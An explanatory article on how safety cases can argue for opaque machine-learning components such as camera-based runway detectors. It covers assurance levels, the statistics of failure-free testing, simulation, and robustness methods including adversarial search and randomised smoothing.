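# When a machine-learning model may remain a black box in a safety case

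## What is a safety case, and how does it set the amount of evidence a model needs?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The system's builder or operator writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor decides whether it is convincing. Regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants, medical devices and air-traffic control, among other things. Makers of large aircraft make a similar argument, called a "safety assessment".

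Safety cases were developed for machinery and ordinary software, where an engineer can say what each part does and why it is there. A machine-learning model trained on examples can recognise a runway or a road sign better than any program a person could write by hand, but even its builders may be unable to say how it reaches a particular answer. Whether a safety case can succeed without that explanation depends on what the case has to establish and how firmly, and that depends on what happens when the model is wrong.

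### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a body of evidence together with a defensible argument for a claim about a system in a particular operating context. The argument explains how the evidence supports the claim. Even a large set of test results needs an explanation of why those results bear on the danger in question before it counts as a safety case.

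Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using a standard scheme called Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is the "goal" at the top. A "strategy" breaks it into smaller goals, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence, called a "solution". Assumptions and context appear beside the goals they qualify.

Suppose a small aircraft has a camera in its nose, and a neural network uses the images to outline the runway on a cockpit display. The top claim might be that the display is acceptably safe for daytime approaches to paved runways in clear weather. To support it, the engineer could address each way the display might mislead the pilot, such as outlining the wrong strip of tarmac. Two smaller claims would address that danger. The first is that the network rarely picks the wrong strip in these conditions, and the second is that a pilot will notice when it does and ignore the display.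 Tests on airports that were not used to develop the network would support the first claim, and simulator trials with pilots would support the second. This part of the argument assumes that the pilot can see the runway, so it no longer holds in fog, even if the network is unchanged.

Because safety depends on context, Paterson and colleagues separate claims about safety from claims about performance. Whether a network that is right 99.9 per cent of the time is safe depends on what the aircraft does when the network is wrong. Their method for learned components therefore starts with the safety requirements of the whole system, then moves on to the data, the training and the tests.

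### What a trained model is

A conventional program follows its instructions. The behaviour of a learned component instead comes essentially from data, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from aerospace, rail and car companies (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021).

In the usual method, supervised learning, developers collect *n* pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Each xᵢ is an input, such as an image written out as a list of numbers, and each yᵢ is the right answer for it, such as the positions of the runway's four corners. They assume that some unknown function *f* connects the two, and look for a function *h* that comes close to it. To find one they choose a family of functions h_θ, where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, or parameters, and a loss *L* that measures how far an answer is from the right one. A training algorithm then adjusts θ to make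 the average loss small:

(1/n) Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

When training ends, the developers usually freeze the parameters θ and install the model. Its inputs can be large. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning works through the example of a camera-based landing aid that takes colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, so each image is a list of 786,432 numbers.

Developers use machine learning for some tasks because they can't write down the full requirements and program them. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, uses the runway as an example. Nobody can describe every way a runway may look in different light and weather and through every quirk of the camera. Developers instead collect many images and hope these cover what the written requirements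 leave out, so the data set takes over part of the job of a specification.

Neural networks break a link that the approval of aviation software depends on. Under DO-178C, the standard for software carried on aircraft, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement that justifies it. A parameter deep inside a network may have the value 0.013 only because, together with all the other parameters, it made the average loss small on the training images. No requirement mentions that parameter. Developers also can't trace a requirement such as "find the near end of the runway in haze" to any particular parameter, because a great many parameters fulfil it together.

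The loss has a practical consequence, which Vidot and colleagues discuss as unintended behaviour. A reviewer who finds a line of code that no requirement justifies can ask for its removal. If a network has learned unwanted behaviour from its data, such as relying on a tint in the training images from one source, there is no such line to find.

### Three meanings of "black box"

People call a model a black box for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

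Sometimes the supplier keeps a model's internals secret. The buyer of a sealed runway detector may see only images going in and coordinates coming out, while the supplier's engineers can inspect the model itself. In principle, a contract or a regulator's right of inspection solves this problem.

A model can be fully open to inspection and still be too complex for anyone to follow. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, had complete access to their runway-finding network because they trained it themselves at Stanford. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, about 98,000 in all. No single number represents "blue sky" or "runway edge"; any such concepts the network has lie in combinations of many numbers. The team recovered some of those combinations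 with an established technique called dictionary learning, but they consider a full account of every decision out of reach for now. They also warn that engineers cannot readily tell from test results alone whether a network has learned what a runway is or relies on something that merely tends to accompany runways.

"Black box" can also mean that a model's behaviour has no traceable link to written requirements. This is a different problem from complexity, and either can occur without the other. For example, anyone can read a five-coefficient formula, fitted to past landings, that predicts how much runway an aircraft will need, but its headwind coefficient comes from the data, not from a requirement. A large conventional program may be too complex for any one person to understand fully, but reviewers can check it piece by piece because every piece has a stated purpose. Regulators have approved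 complex software on that basis for decades. A deep neural network is both hard to follow and untraceable, so reviewers cannot check it piece by piece.

From here on, "black box" and "opaque model" refer to models that people cannot follow or cannot trace to requirements, even when they can see every parameter. The terms do not cover models that are hidden only for commercial reasons.

### Explainability, robustness and generalisation

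Discussions of trustworthy models lean on three words that are easy to run together.

Explainability is the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a model produces its results. EASA adds that the detail and timing must suit the recipient, and it distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. Development explainability serves engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, who want close detail about the model's inner workings and can spend weeks studying it. Operational explainability serves the pilot or air-traffic controller, who needs to understand an output soon enough to act on it and may have no use for an account of the network's internal features.

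Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs are disturbed, unusual or adverse: a dirty lens, a rare combination of light and weather, an image someone has altered to deceive the model. One ingredient has a precise form. A model *f* is stable around an input *x* if small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Stability in this sense is not correctness. A detector that reported the same runway position for every image would pass perfectly.

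Generalisation is a model's ability to perform as well on new data from its intended conditions, called the operational design domain, as on the data used in development. For the landing aid in EASA's paper, these conditions include altitude, distance from the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. Generalisation is good when there is only a small gap between r̂, the model's average error on its training data, and *r*, its average error over everything the domain could present. Developers can't calculate *r* without every possible image, so they have to estimate or bound it. They also have to avoid overestimating the model's performance, so the landing aid's developers divided up runways and landings carefully to make sure the tests would include runways the network had not been trained on.

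EASA uses "robustness" as an umbrella that covers generalisation as well. Keeping the two apart is more useful here, because a model can have any one of the three properties and lack the others. Three invented runway detectors make the point:

- A short rule picks out the brightest long stripe in the lower half of the picture. Everyone can follow it, so it is explainable. It fails at an ordinary new airport with a pale taxiway, and sun glinting off a wet road defeats it too.
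- A deep network finds runways accurately at hundreds of new airports in the weather its designers intended, so it generalises. A smear on the lens throws its answer off by half a runway, and nobody can say what it looks at.
- Another deep network has trained on only three airports, but with every kind of blur, rain and dirt added to the images. At those airports it shrugs off disturbances, so it is robust there. At a fourth airport on a clear day it is lost, and it is no easier to understand than the network before it.

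Evidence of one property is therefore not evidence of another, so being able to explain a model does not show that it will cope.

### From hazard to severity, target and assurance level

Engineers decide how much of each property a safety case needs by starting from the harm and working backwards. This method is most fully worked out for large aircraft. The steps below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out acceptable ways of meeting its main rule on aircraft systems.

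The work begins with a hazard assessment. Early in the design, engineers list what each function of the aircraft is for and how it could fail. Runway guidance, for example, could disappear with a warning, freeze without one, or be wrong but look right. Because the assessment concerns the function rather than the technology behind it, a neural network starts from the same hazards as a conventional program doing the same job, although it may add new ways for them to arise.

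Next the engineers rate how bad each failure would be for the aircraft, the crew and everyone else on board or nearby. They account for anything that reduces the effect, such as another system that still performs the same function or a crew able to recognise the failure and respond, and for anything that can make it worse, such as bad weather or a heavy workload.

The severity of a failure determines how often it is allowed to happen. It also determines the component's development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously people must develop and check the component. In industry guidelines that the FAA recognises, the levels run from E, the least demanding, to A.

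| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Largest acceptable probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Analysis the FAA expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None set | E | Check that the item cannot disturb other functions |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D | The same check; no calculation |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C | Service history of similar systems, or reasoned assessment, with figures for some complex systems |
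| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B | Detailed analysis, usually with calculated probabilities |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A | The same detailed analysis, plus a demonstration that no single failure is enough |

Other industries have their own scales, such as SIL 1 to 4 for industrial equipment and ASIL A to D for cars. The letters are easy to confuse, because A is the strictest level in aviation but the least strict of the four for cars.

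The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a simple division. The goal is for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

If every commercial aircraft carried a system that just met the 10⁻⁹ target for some catastrophic failure, that failure would happen somewhere in the world about once in ten years. This estimate uses the roughly forty million commercial flights a year that Valentin and colleagues cite and assumes that each lasts two and a half hours, which gives about a hundred million flight hours a year.

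The calculation is slightly different for landing systems. When a risk exists only in one phase of flight, the FAA applies the limit per flight and does not let designers average the risk over hours of cruising. For landing guidance whose failure could be catastrophic, the target is in effect one such failure in a billion landings, however long the flights are.

### Why an assurance level is not a failure rate

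Level A does not mean "fails less than once in a billion hours", even though the table lists the letter and the number side by side.

Failure probabilities suit hardware because electronic parts break at random, and a manufacturer can run thousands of them and count the failures. Software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Aviation safety assessments therefore treat only hardware as liable to random failure, and EASA notes that the reliability of software is "not quantified per se". The probability calculation covers the computer and the sensors, and the assurance level sets how thoroughly people must check the software for mistakes.

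Engineers could find design errors in simple equipment by testing everything it might do. This became impossible with complex, interconnected systems, either because nobody could list all their states or because there were too many to test. The FAA accepts development assurance in place of exhaustive testing. This is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a failure would be more severe. Approval of complex software has never depended on testing alone, and people's ability to read and trace the program helped make up for incomplete testing.

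DO-178C requires more evidence at each level from D up to A. At level D, developers must show that the software meets its top-level requirements, but they need not review the source code or measure how much of it their tests run. At level C, they must review the code, and the tests must run every statement in it. At level B, the tests must also take every decision in the code both ways, and at level A, testers must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

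The effect of a neural network's opacity depends on the level. At level D, opacity matters little, because assessors would have treated an ordinary program largely as a black box too. Higher levels increasingly require evidence about the inside of the software, and the usual measures provide little of it for a network. The program that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition with few decisions, so a single image may exercise nearly every line. The parameters determine what the network does with that image, and a line-by-line review of the code does not cover them.

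Learned models also blur the boundary between mistakes and random failures. A network can be developed with great care and still misplace the runway in some fraction of images, because its answers are statistical estimates. EASA therefore asks for learning assurance, its name for the planned actions that show errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected. Wherever the safety assessment needs figures, it also asks for a cautious estimate of how often the learned component will fail. The agency acknowledges that connecting the probabilities of machine learning with those of safety analysis is difficult. A network at a high level would thus have to meet requirements for rigour that were designed for readable code, as well as a numerical requirement that doesn't apply to ordinary software.

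### One network in three roles

The runway detector is a good test case because the same network can be used for tasks with very different safety stakes. It receives an image from the approach and returns the position of the runway's corners. A conventional program then calculates the aircraft's position from these corners and the runway's known dimensions. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) treats detection as the basis for every later step, since an error in detection carries through to the landing guidance. From several kilometres out, the runway may be fewer than ten pixels wide, and Valentin and colleagues estimate that an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach.

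The three classifications that follow are illustrative. A real one would depend on the aircraft, the operation and the regulator's agreement.

In the mildest role, the network drives an advisory display for a pilot who can see the runway through the windscreen. If the outline lands on a taxiway, the pilot is briefly distracted and disregards it. That is a minor failure, so the level is D. This classification assumes that the pilot will catch the error, and the FAA gives credit for crew action only if the crew will recognise the problem and can respond in time without exceptional skill. The FAA also considers numerical estimates of crew error unfeasible, so the assumption has to be supported by judgement and simulator trials. It is easy to get wrong. The real landing aid in EASA's paper also only displayed guidance to a pilot in clear daylight, yet EASA assumed it could contribute to failures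 up to hazardous, two classes worse than minor. A pilot may follow the glide path that such a display computes instead of relying only on the view outside.

In the middle role, the crew flies by the network's guidance, but an independent instrument checks it, such as a receiver for the radio beams of an instrument landing system. When the two disagree, the crew gets a warning, abandons the approach and climbs away. Losing guidance close to the ground suddenly increases the crew's workload and reduces the safety margin, so the failure is major and the level is C. The network could still be wrong without the check catching it. If that would be catastrophic, its probability must stay around 10⁻⁹. The network's lower level is therefore justified only if the instrument is independent and catches the error.

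In the most critical role, the network supplies the only guidance for an automatic landing when the crew cannot see the ground. A wrong but plausible position can lead the aircraft to fly into terrain. This failure is catastrophic, so the level is A, which EASA does not currently allow for learned components. A design with no backup would also be unacceptable because the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. Adding a second camera and computer would protect against a broken part but not against a mistake in what the network has learned, because both computers would run the same parameters and could misread the same runway in the same way.

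## How far can testing alone support a model nobody can explain?

The purely statistical argument relies on the fact that testers can count a network's mistakes without understanding the network. They draw inputs at random from the conditions in which people will use the model, check each output, and calculate from the number of failures how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. The calculation is the same for a five-line rule and a network with millions of parameters.

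Some developers want approval to rest largely on this kind of evidence. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) describe a runway detector for Xwing's autonomous cargo aircraft and deliberately treat the network as a black box. They argue that network designs change too quickly for anyone to certify each one, and that allowing only interpretable models would sacrifice performance that could itself improve safety. They think knowledge of the inner layers may help with debugging, but that approval should depend on how the whole system performs. Whether testing can provide enough evidence depends mostly on the failure rate the developers have to demonstrate.

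### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose a model fails with some unknown probability *p* each time it is used, and that the trials are independent. It then has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through *n* trials without failing. For 95 per cent confidence, testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

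n ≈ 3/p

To claim that a runway detector fails on fewer than one approach in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 approaches in a row without a failure. A detector that fails at least that often would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The same formula works for hours of operation if *p* is a rate per hour.

| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Severity with this limit in aviation | Failure-free hours needed | The same, for one unit running non-stop | Total hours needed if one failure occurs |
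|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 3,000 | 4 months | 4,700 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 470,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 4.7 billion |

The last column comes from the probability of seeing at most one failure, which falls to 5 per cent when the expected number of failures reaches about 4.7, compared with 3 when no failures are allowed. Allowing one failure lengthens the test by more than half. Testers also have to decide beforehand how many failures they will accept. If they plan to accept none and extend the test only if one occurs, the chance of passing a model that is exactly at the limit rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

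When the target failure rate is modest, a model can fail some tests and still meet it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a road-sign detector that may miss at most 2 stop signs in 1,000, which testing must show with 99.99 per cent confidence. On 100,000 test images of stop signs, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149, whereas a detector exactly at the limit would miss about 200.

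### The classic results

Engineers faced this arithmetic long before neural networks were a concern. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years to produce one failure.

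Repairing faults as testing finds them doesn't make testing alone enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if this rapid improvement had continued all the way to the target, the programmers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the common faults first, so the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to appear.

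Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same place from a different theory of probability. They took a Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without failure is

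t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will survive another 1,000. To expect an even chance of surviving a billion hours, an observer must first watch it run for a billion without failure. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours can end up believing that the system will survive a million only if they more or less believed it before testing.

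The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), where Kalra and Paddock estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation for injuries gives only 3.9 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

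### Prior knowledge and fleet data

Assessors usually know something before testing begins, and statisticians have tried to use that knowledge without exaggerating it. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a partial belief and assumes the worst about everything the belief does not specify.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure, before any testing, that a failure rate is no higher than 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is no higher than 10⁻⁹. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 90 per cent probability that the rate is exactly 10⁻¹⁰ and a 10 per cent probability that it is just above 10⁻⁹. The odds in the system's favour start at 9 to 1, and *t* hours without failure multiply them by e^((10⁻⁹ − 10⁻¹⁰)t). They reach the required 19 to 1 after about 830 million hours. That is little more than a quarter of the 3 billion hours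 required by the classical calculation, but it is still about 95,000 years, and it depends on the assessor being nearly convinced before testing starts.

Justifying that initial belief is harder than doing the mathematics. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) recall that some of them had earlier improved on Kalra and Paddock's calculation with a Bayesian method for including prior knowledge, but had not shown where to get that knowledge. For ordinary software, some of it could come from reviewing the code, but for an opaque model it has to come from elsewhere, such as experience with similar models or evidence of robustness.

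Fleets in service can gather miles much faster than test drivers. Three thousand cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would pass 275 million miles in less than two years. But the evidence arrives only after the public has taken the risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes a policy choice that testing cannot settle. Early release might improve the cars sooner and save more lives overall, but a crash caused by an immature system could provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

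Engineers were still arguing over the 2016 calculation in December 2025. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of a mailing-list exchange, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini defending it on the grounds that anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving must wait a long time before claiming an acceptable level of safety. Strigini also points out that the calculation assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. That assumption fits driverless fleets badly if their makers keep updating the software.

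In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) propose a safety case that changes during service. Their example is a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in its original tests. In simulated driving, a monitor measures the share of nearby cones the detector misses. Confidence in the safety claim rises slowly while that share stays within its limit and drops at once when it exceeds it. They deliberately avoid a standard Bayesian update because a long good record would soften the effect of a new violation. Their method gives up some statistical exactness for a quick warning that the original evidence may no longer hold. It does not reduce the time needed to prove a very low failure rate.

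### What a clean record takes for granted

All these figures assume that the test inputs resemble real use. Engineers call the frequency of each kind of input in real use the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. Machine-learning data sets are especially prone to mismatch because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, developers often collect similar amounts of data for every category, whatever the proportions in service, so that the model learns all of them.

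A model may also receive inputs from outside its intended conditions. Kläs and colleagues imagine their German stop-sign detector being used in France or on a redesigned sign. They count every such case as a failure, because nobody can test the unlimited range of out-of-scope inputs. If 5 inputs in 10,000 are out of scope, the detector must miss no more than about 1.5 signs in 1,000 within its scope to meet an overall limit of 2 in 1,000. That correction is small, but with a target of 10⁻⁹, out-of-scope inputs alone would break the limit unless they were rarer than one in a billion or something else caught them. Expert estimates of how people will use a product are far less precise than that.

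Camera images are often not independent trials, because successive images from one landing show the same runway in the same light through the same lens. Durand and colleagues set aside 3,488 real images from nine flights for their final test. If a tester found no failures, counting each image as a separate trial would support a claim of less than one failure per 1,160 images. Counting each flight as a trial would support only the claim that the detector fails on fewer than 28 per cent of flights. Durand and colleagues guard against a related error by never putting images from the same landing in both the training set and the final test. They also keep the test images away from the developers.

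Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. Butler and Finelli noted that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. With images, someone usually has to mark the right answer by hand. If the markers mislabel one image in 1,000, testers cannot confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000 without rechecking every disagreement between marker and model. Even then, they will miss cases where both made the same mistake, such as choosing the same wrong strip of tarmac.

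Finally, the count applies only to the exact version of the model that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. Engineers regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time. Retraining a neural network is a particularly awkward repair because it can change every parameter at once and so make correct answers wrong. Even without retraining, moving a network to an aircraft's computer can alter it, for instance by rounding its parameters, so Durand and colleagues calculate the final performance figures on the converted version.

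### Simulation and recorded data

Computers can make testing much faster. If a machine could simulate one landing approach per second, a thousand machines would finish three billion approaches in 35 days. This helps most with systems that act rarely. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a system receives one input a month, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. That system needs 16 days of testing to reach a target that would take a flight-control computer over a million years.

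In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and accepted that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Such tests still leave doubt about the test equipment and the method used to judge which answers are right. Three billion simulated landings without a failure are weak evidence about real ones if the simulator never reproduces the kind of glare that blinds the real camera. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to show that the simulator leaves out hardly anything that could cause a failure, and they can check that only against real flights, which are scarce.

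Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, want engineers to justify a simulator's realism, show that it covers enough scenarios, and do at least some real testing to confirm the results. Durand and colleagues use an algorithm that varies simulated conditions, such as the distance from the runway and the angle of descent, to look for the boundary between success and failure. It also fits a statistical model to estimate the overall failure probability. This method needs far fewer trials than random sampling, but its estimate depends on both the fitted model and the simulator. Real flights close to the predicted boundary can test both.

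Recorded camera data contains real glare and lens dirt, and developers can easily replay it through each new version of a model. However, recordings become a less reliable test with repeated use, because developers gradually tune the model to them. Recordings also cannot show what the camera would have seen if the model's mistake had sent the aircraft somewhere else.

### Weighting failures by how often they matter

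The method of Zhao and colleagues is an attempt to get more out of each test image by testing the area around it. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the model fails in each, and weight the result by how often real inputs land there:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies its next input, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input comes from cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell.

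Dong and colleagues develop the method on a toy problem in which a model labels points in a square. They divide the square into 250 × 250 cells, each slightly smaller than the shortest distance between two points with different labels, so that one right answer should hold throughout each cell. They then estimate from the collected data how often inputs fall in each cell. To check robustness, they sample random points inside each cell and see how often the model errs. They count a cell that contains both labels as a complete failure.

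Averaging equally over all the cells gave a failure rate of 0.30 per cent, which understated the risk in use. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fell in it raised the rate to 0.49 per cent, because the model made most of its mistakes near the border between the two labels, where inputs were also common.

The method's own confidence limit deserves less trust. It was less than a thousandth of a percentage point above the estimate, while the model's error on ordinary test data was 1.8 per cent, nearly four times the estimate. The limit allows for sampling error but not for errors in the method's seven assumptions. The most worrying assumption concerns cells that contain no data, where the assessors take the model's own majority answer as the truth. A model that is consistently wrong throughout such a cell is therefore scored as making no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that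 this is a strong assumption if the model has regions where it performs very badly.

The problem is worse for images, because splitting each of the 786,432 numbers in one of EASA's landing images into only two ranges would create 2^786,432 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers, eight in some experiments, and examine a random sample of regions. For a small ground robot that reads traffic signs, they trained a second detector on images altered to mislead it, which is meant to make a model more robust. Average precision on ordinary test images fell from 0.98 to 0.81, and the weighted estimates showed that such training can reduce overall reliability. The method is useful for comparing models and finding weak spots, but it does not make it feasible to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷.

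### Where testing can carry the case

For minor failures, testing can provide most of the evidence in the safety case. An ordinary trial programme can accumulate three thousand hours, and small errors in the operational profile or the labels do not obscure whether the model meets a target of 10⁻³. Level D also requires little evidence about the software's internal workings.

Testing alone is practical only for models whose failures would be about "major" at worst, as Xwing's detector shows. Durand and colleagues put the detector at level C, with a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches. Showing that it meets this target takes 30,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's cargo airline makes more than 400 flights a week, so cameras on every aircraft could record that many approaches in about 75 weeks. In a demonstration that the team deliberately cut short, the detector's estimated failure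 rate was 58 times the target. One remedy they suggest is to use it only within two nautical miles of the runway. Testing could plausibly show that a better version meets the target, because other instruments and conventional software check the detector's output before anything acts on it.

The same airline would need 1,400 years to demonstrate 10⁻⁷ per approach and 144,000 years to demonstrate 10⁻⁹. A very large fleet might eventually supply the evidence for hazardous failures, but only after approval. Testing alone cannot support the safety case for catastrophic failures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, even though its writers concede that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

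Nobody tests conventional flight software to 10⁻⁹ either. Aviation relies on development assurance instead, because its standard-writers found no trustworthy way to calculate a failure probability for software. Littlewood and Strigini thought this an evasion, because good practice does not prove that the program is good enough, while the UK Military Aviation Authority holds that testing cannot replace development assurance. But an opaque network lacks the readable, traceable code that helps make up for incomplete testing of a conventional program, so the gap between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ is harder to fill.

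The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect and how much testing they can do. Littlewood and Strigini never claimed that one number applies to all software, and in 2011 they objected to readers who credited them with 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Designers can also require less of the software by adding separate protection. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s did not let them assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a system that had to be safer needed such protection.

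## What can be shown about robustness without understanding the model?

A runway detector may handle 30,000 recorded approaches and fail on the next because of a little extra glare or a speck of dirt on the lens. Engineers can study the effects of such disturbances without knowing how the model works. The weakest methods can only find failures, while the strongest can prove that no disturbance of a stated kind and size will cause one.

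### Damaged images and worst-case searches

The simplest method is to degrade test images whose correct answers are known. Testers blur the images, add glare or simulate sensor noise, in steps from barely visible to severe, and run the model on each version. For the runway detector, they might record how much blur moves a detected corner more than two pixels out of place, which is enough to spoil the position calculation. If the detector fails in glare that pilots encounter every week, its designers must either exclude such glare from the operational design domain or retrain the model.

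These tests address real hazards but only sample them. Five kinds of disturbance, each at ten strengths, make 100,000 combinations for every image. Artificial glare may also affect the camera's picture differently from real glare.

Random damage also rarely hits a network's weakest point. A worst-case search looks for that point deliberately. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss *L* smaller; the search leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss larger:

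x ← x + η · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss, and η is the size of the step. After each step, the program pulls back any pixel value that has changed by more than a set limit, then repeats. This technique, projected gradient descent, often produces an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the network gets wrong.

A successful search for an altered image that makes the network fail is conclusive, because anyone can run the image through the network and see the failure. An unsuccessful search proves much less. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that researchers broke many proposed defences with stronger attacks after the known attacks had failed. A yearly contest for programs that check neural networks now includes 60 problems built to expose this weakness, some with failures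 hidden where gradient searches tend to miss them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a simple program relying on gradient search found none of the failures, while the contest's winner found 45.

### A precise claim about small disturbances

To prove anything, engineers first have to say exactly what a small disturbance is. A classifier *f*, meaning a model that picks one label from a list, is locally robust at an input *x* if its answer stays the same for every input within a distance ε:

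‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

The claim depends on how distance is measured. One common measure is the largest change to any single number in the image. Under this measure, a limit of ε = 2/255 lets every pixel value move by up to two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Another common measure, Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a Euclidean distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80 steps each or a thousand by 8 each.

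A stable answer can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model's answer is correct and provably stays the same under any change within the stated distance.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee without anyone examining the model's internals. It turns any classifier *f* into a new classifier, *g*, that decides by majority vote. To classify an image, a program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, and runs them all through *f*. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The new classifier *g* returns the label that *f* would choose most often under this noise.

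Suppose *f* chooses the leading label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* then gives the same answer for every image within the Euclidean distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

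The theorem works because a small shift in the image leaves the new cloud of noisy copies heavily overlapping the old one, so the votes can't change much, whatever *f* does. Cohen and colleagues worked out which *f* would lose the most votes for a given shift, and found that even with that *f* the leading label keeps its lead if the shift is smaller than R. They assumed nothing about the inside of *f*, which could be a network of any size or even a program that answers partly at random.

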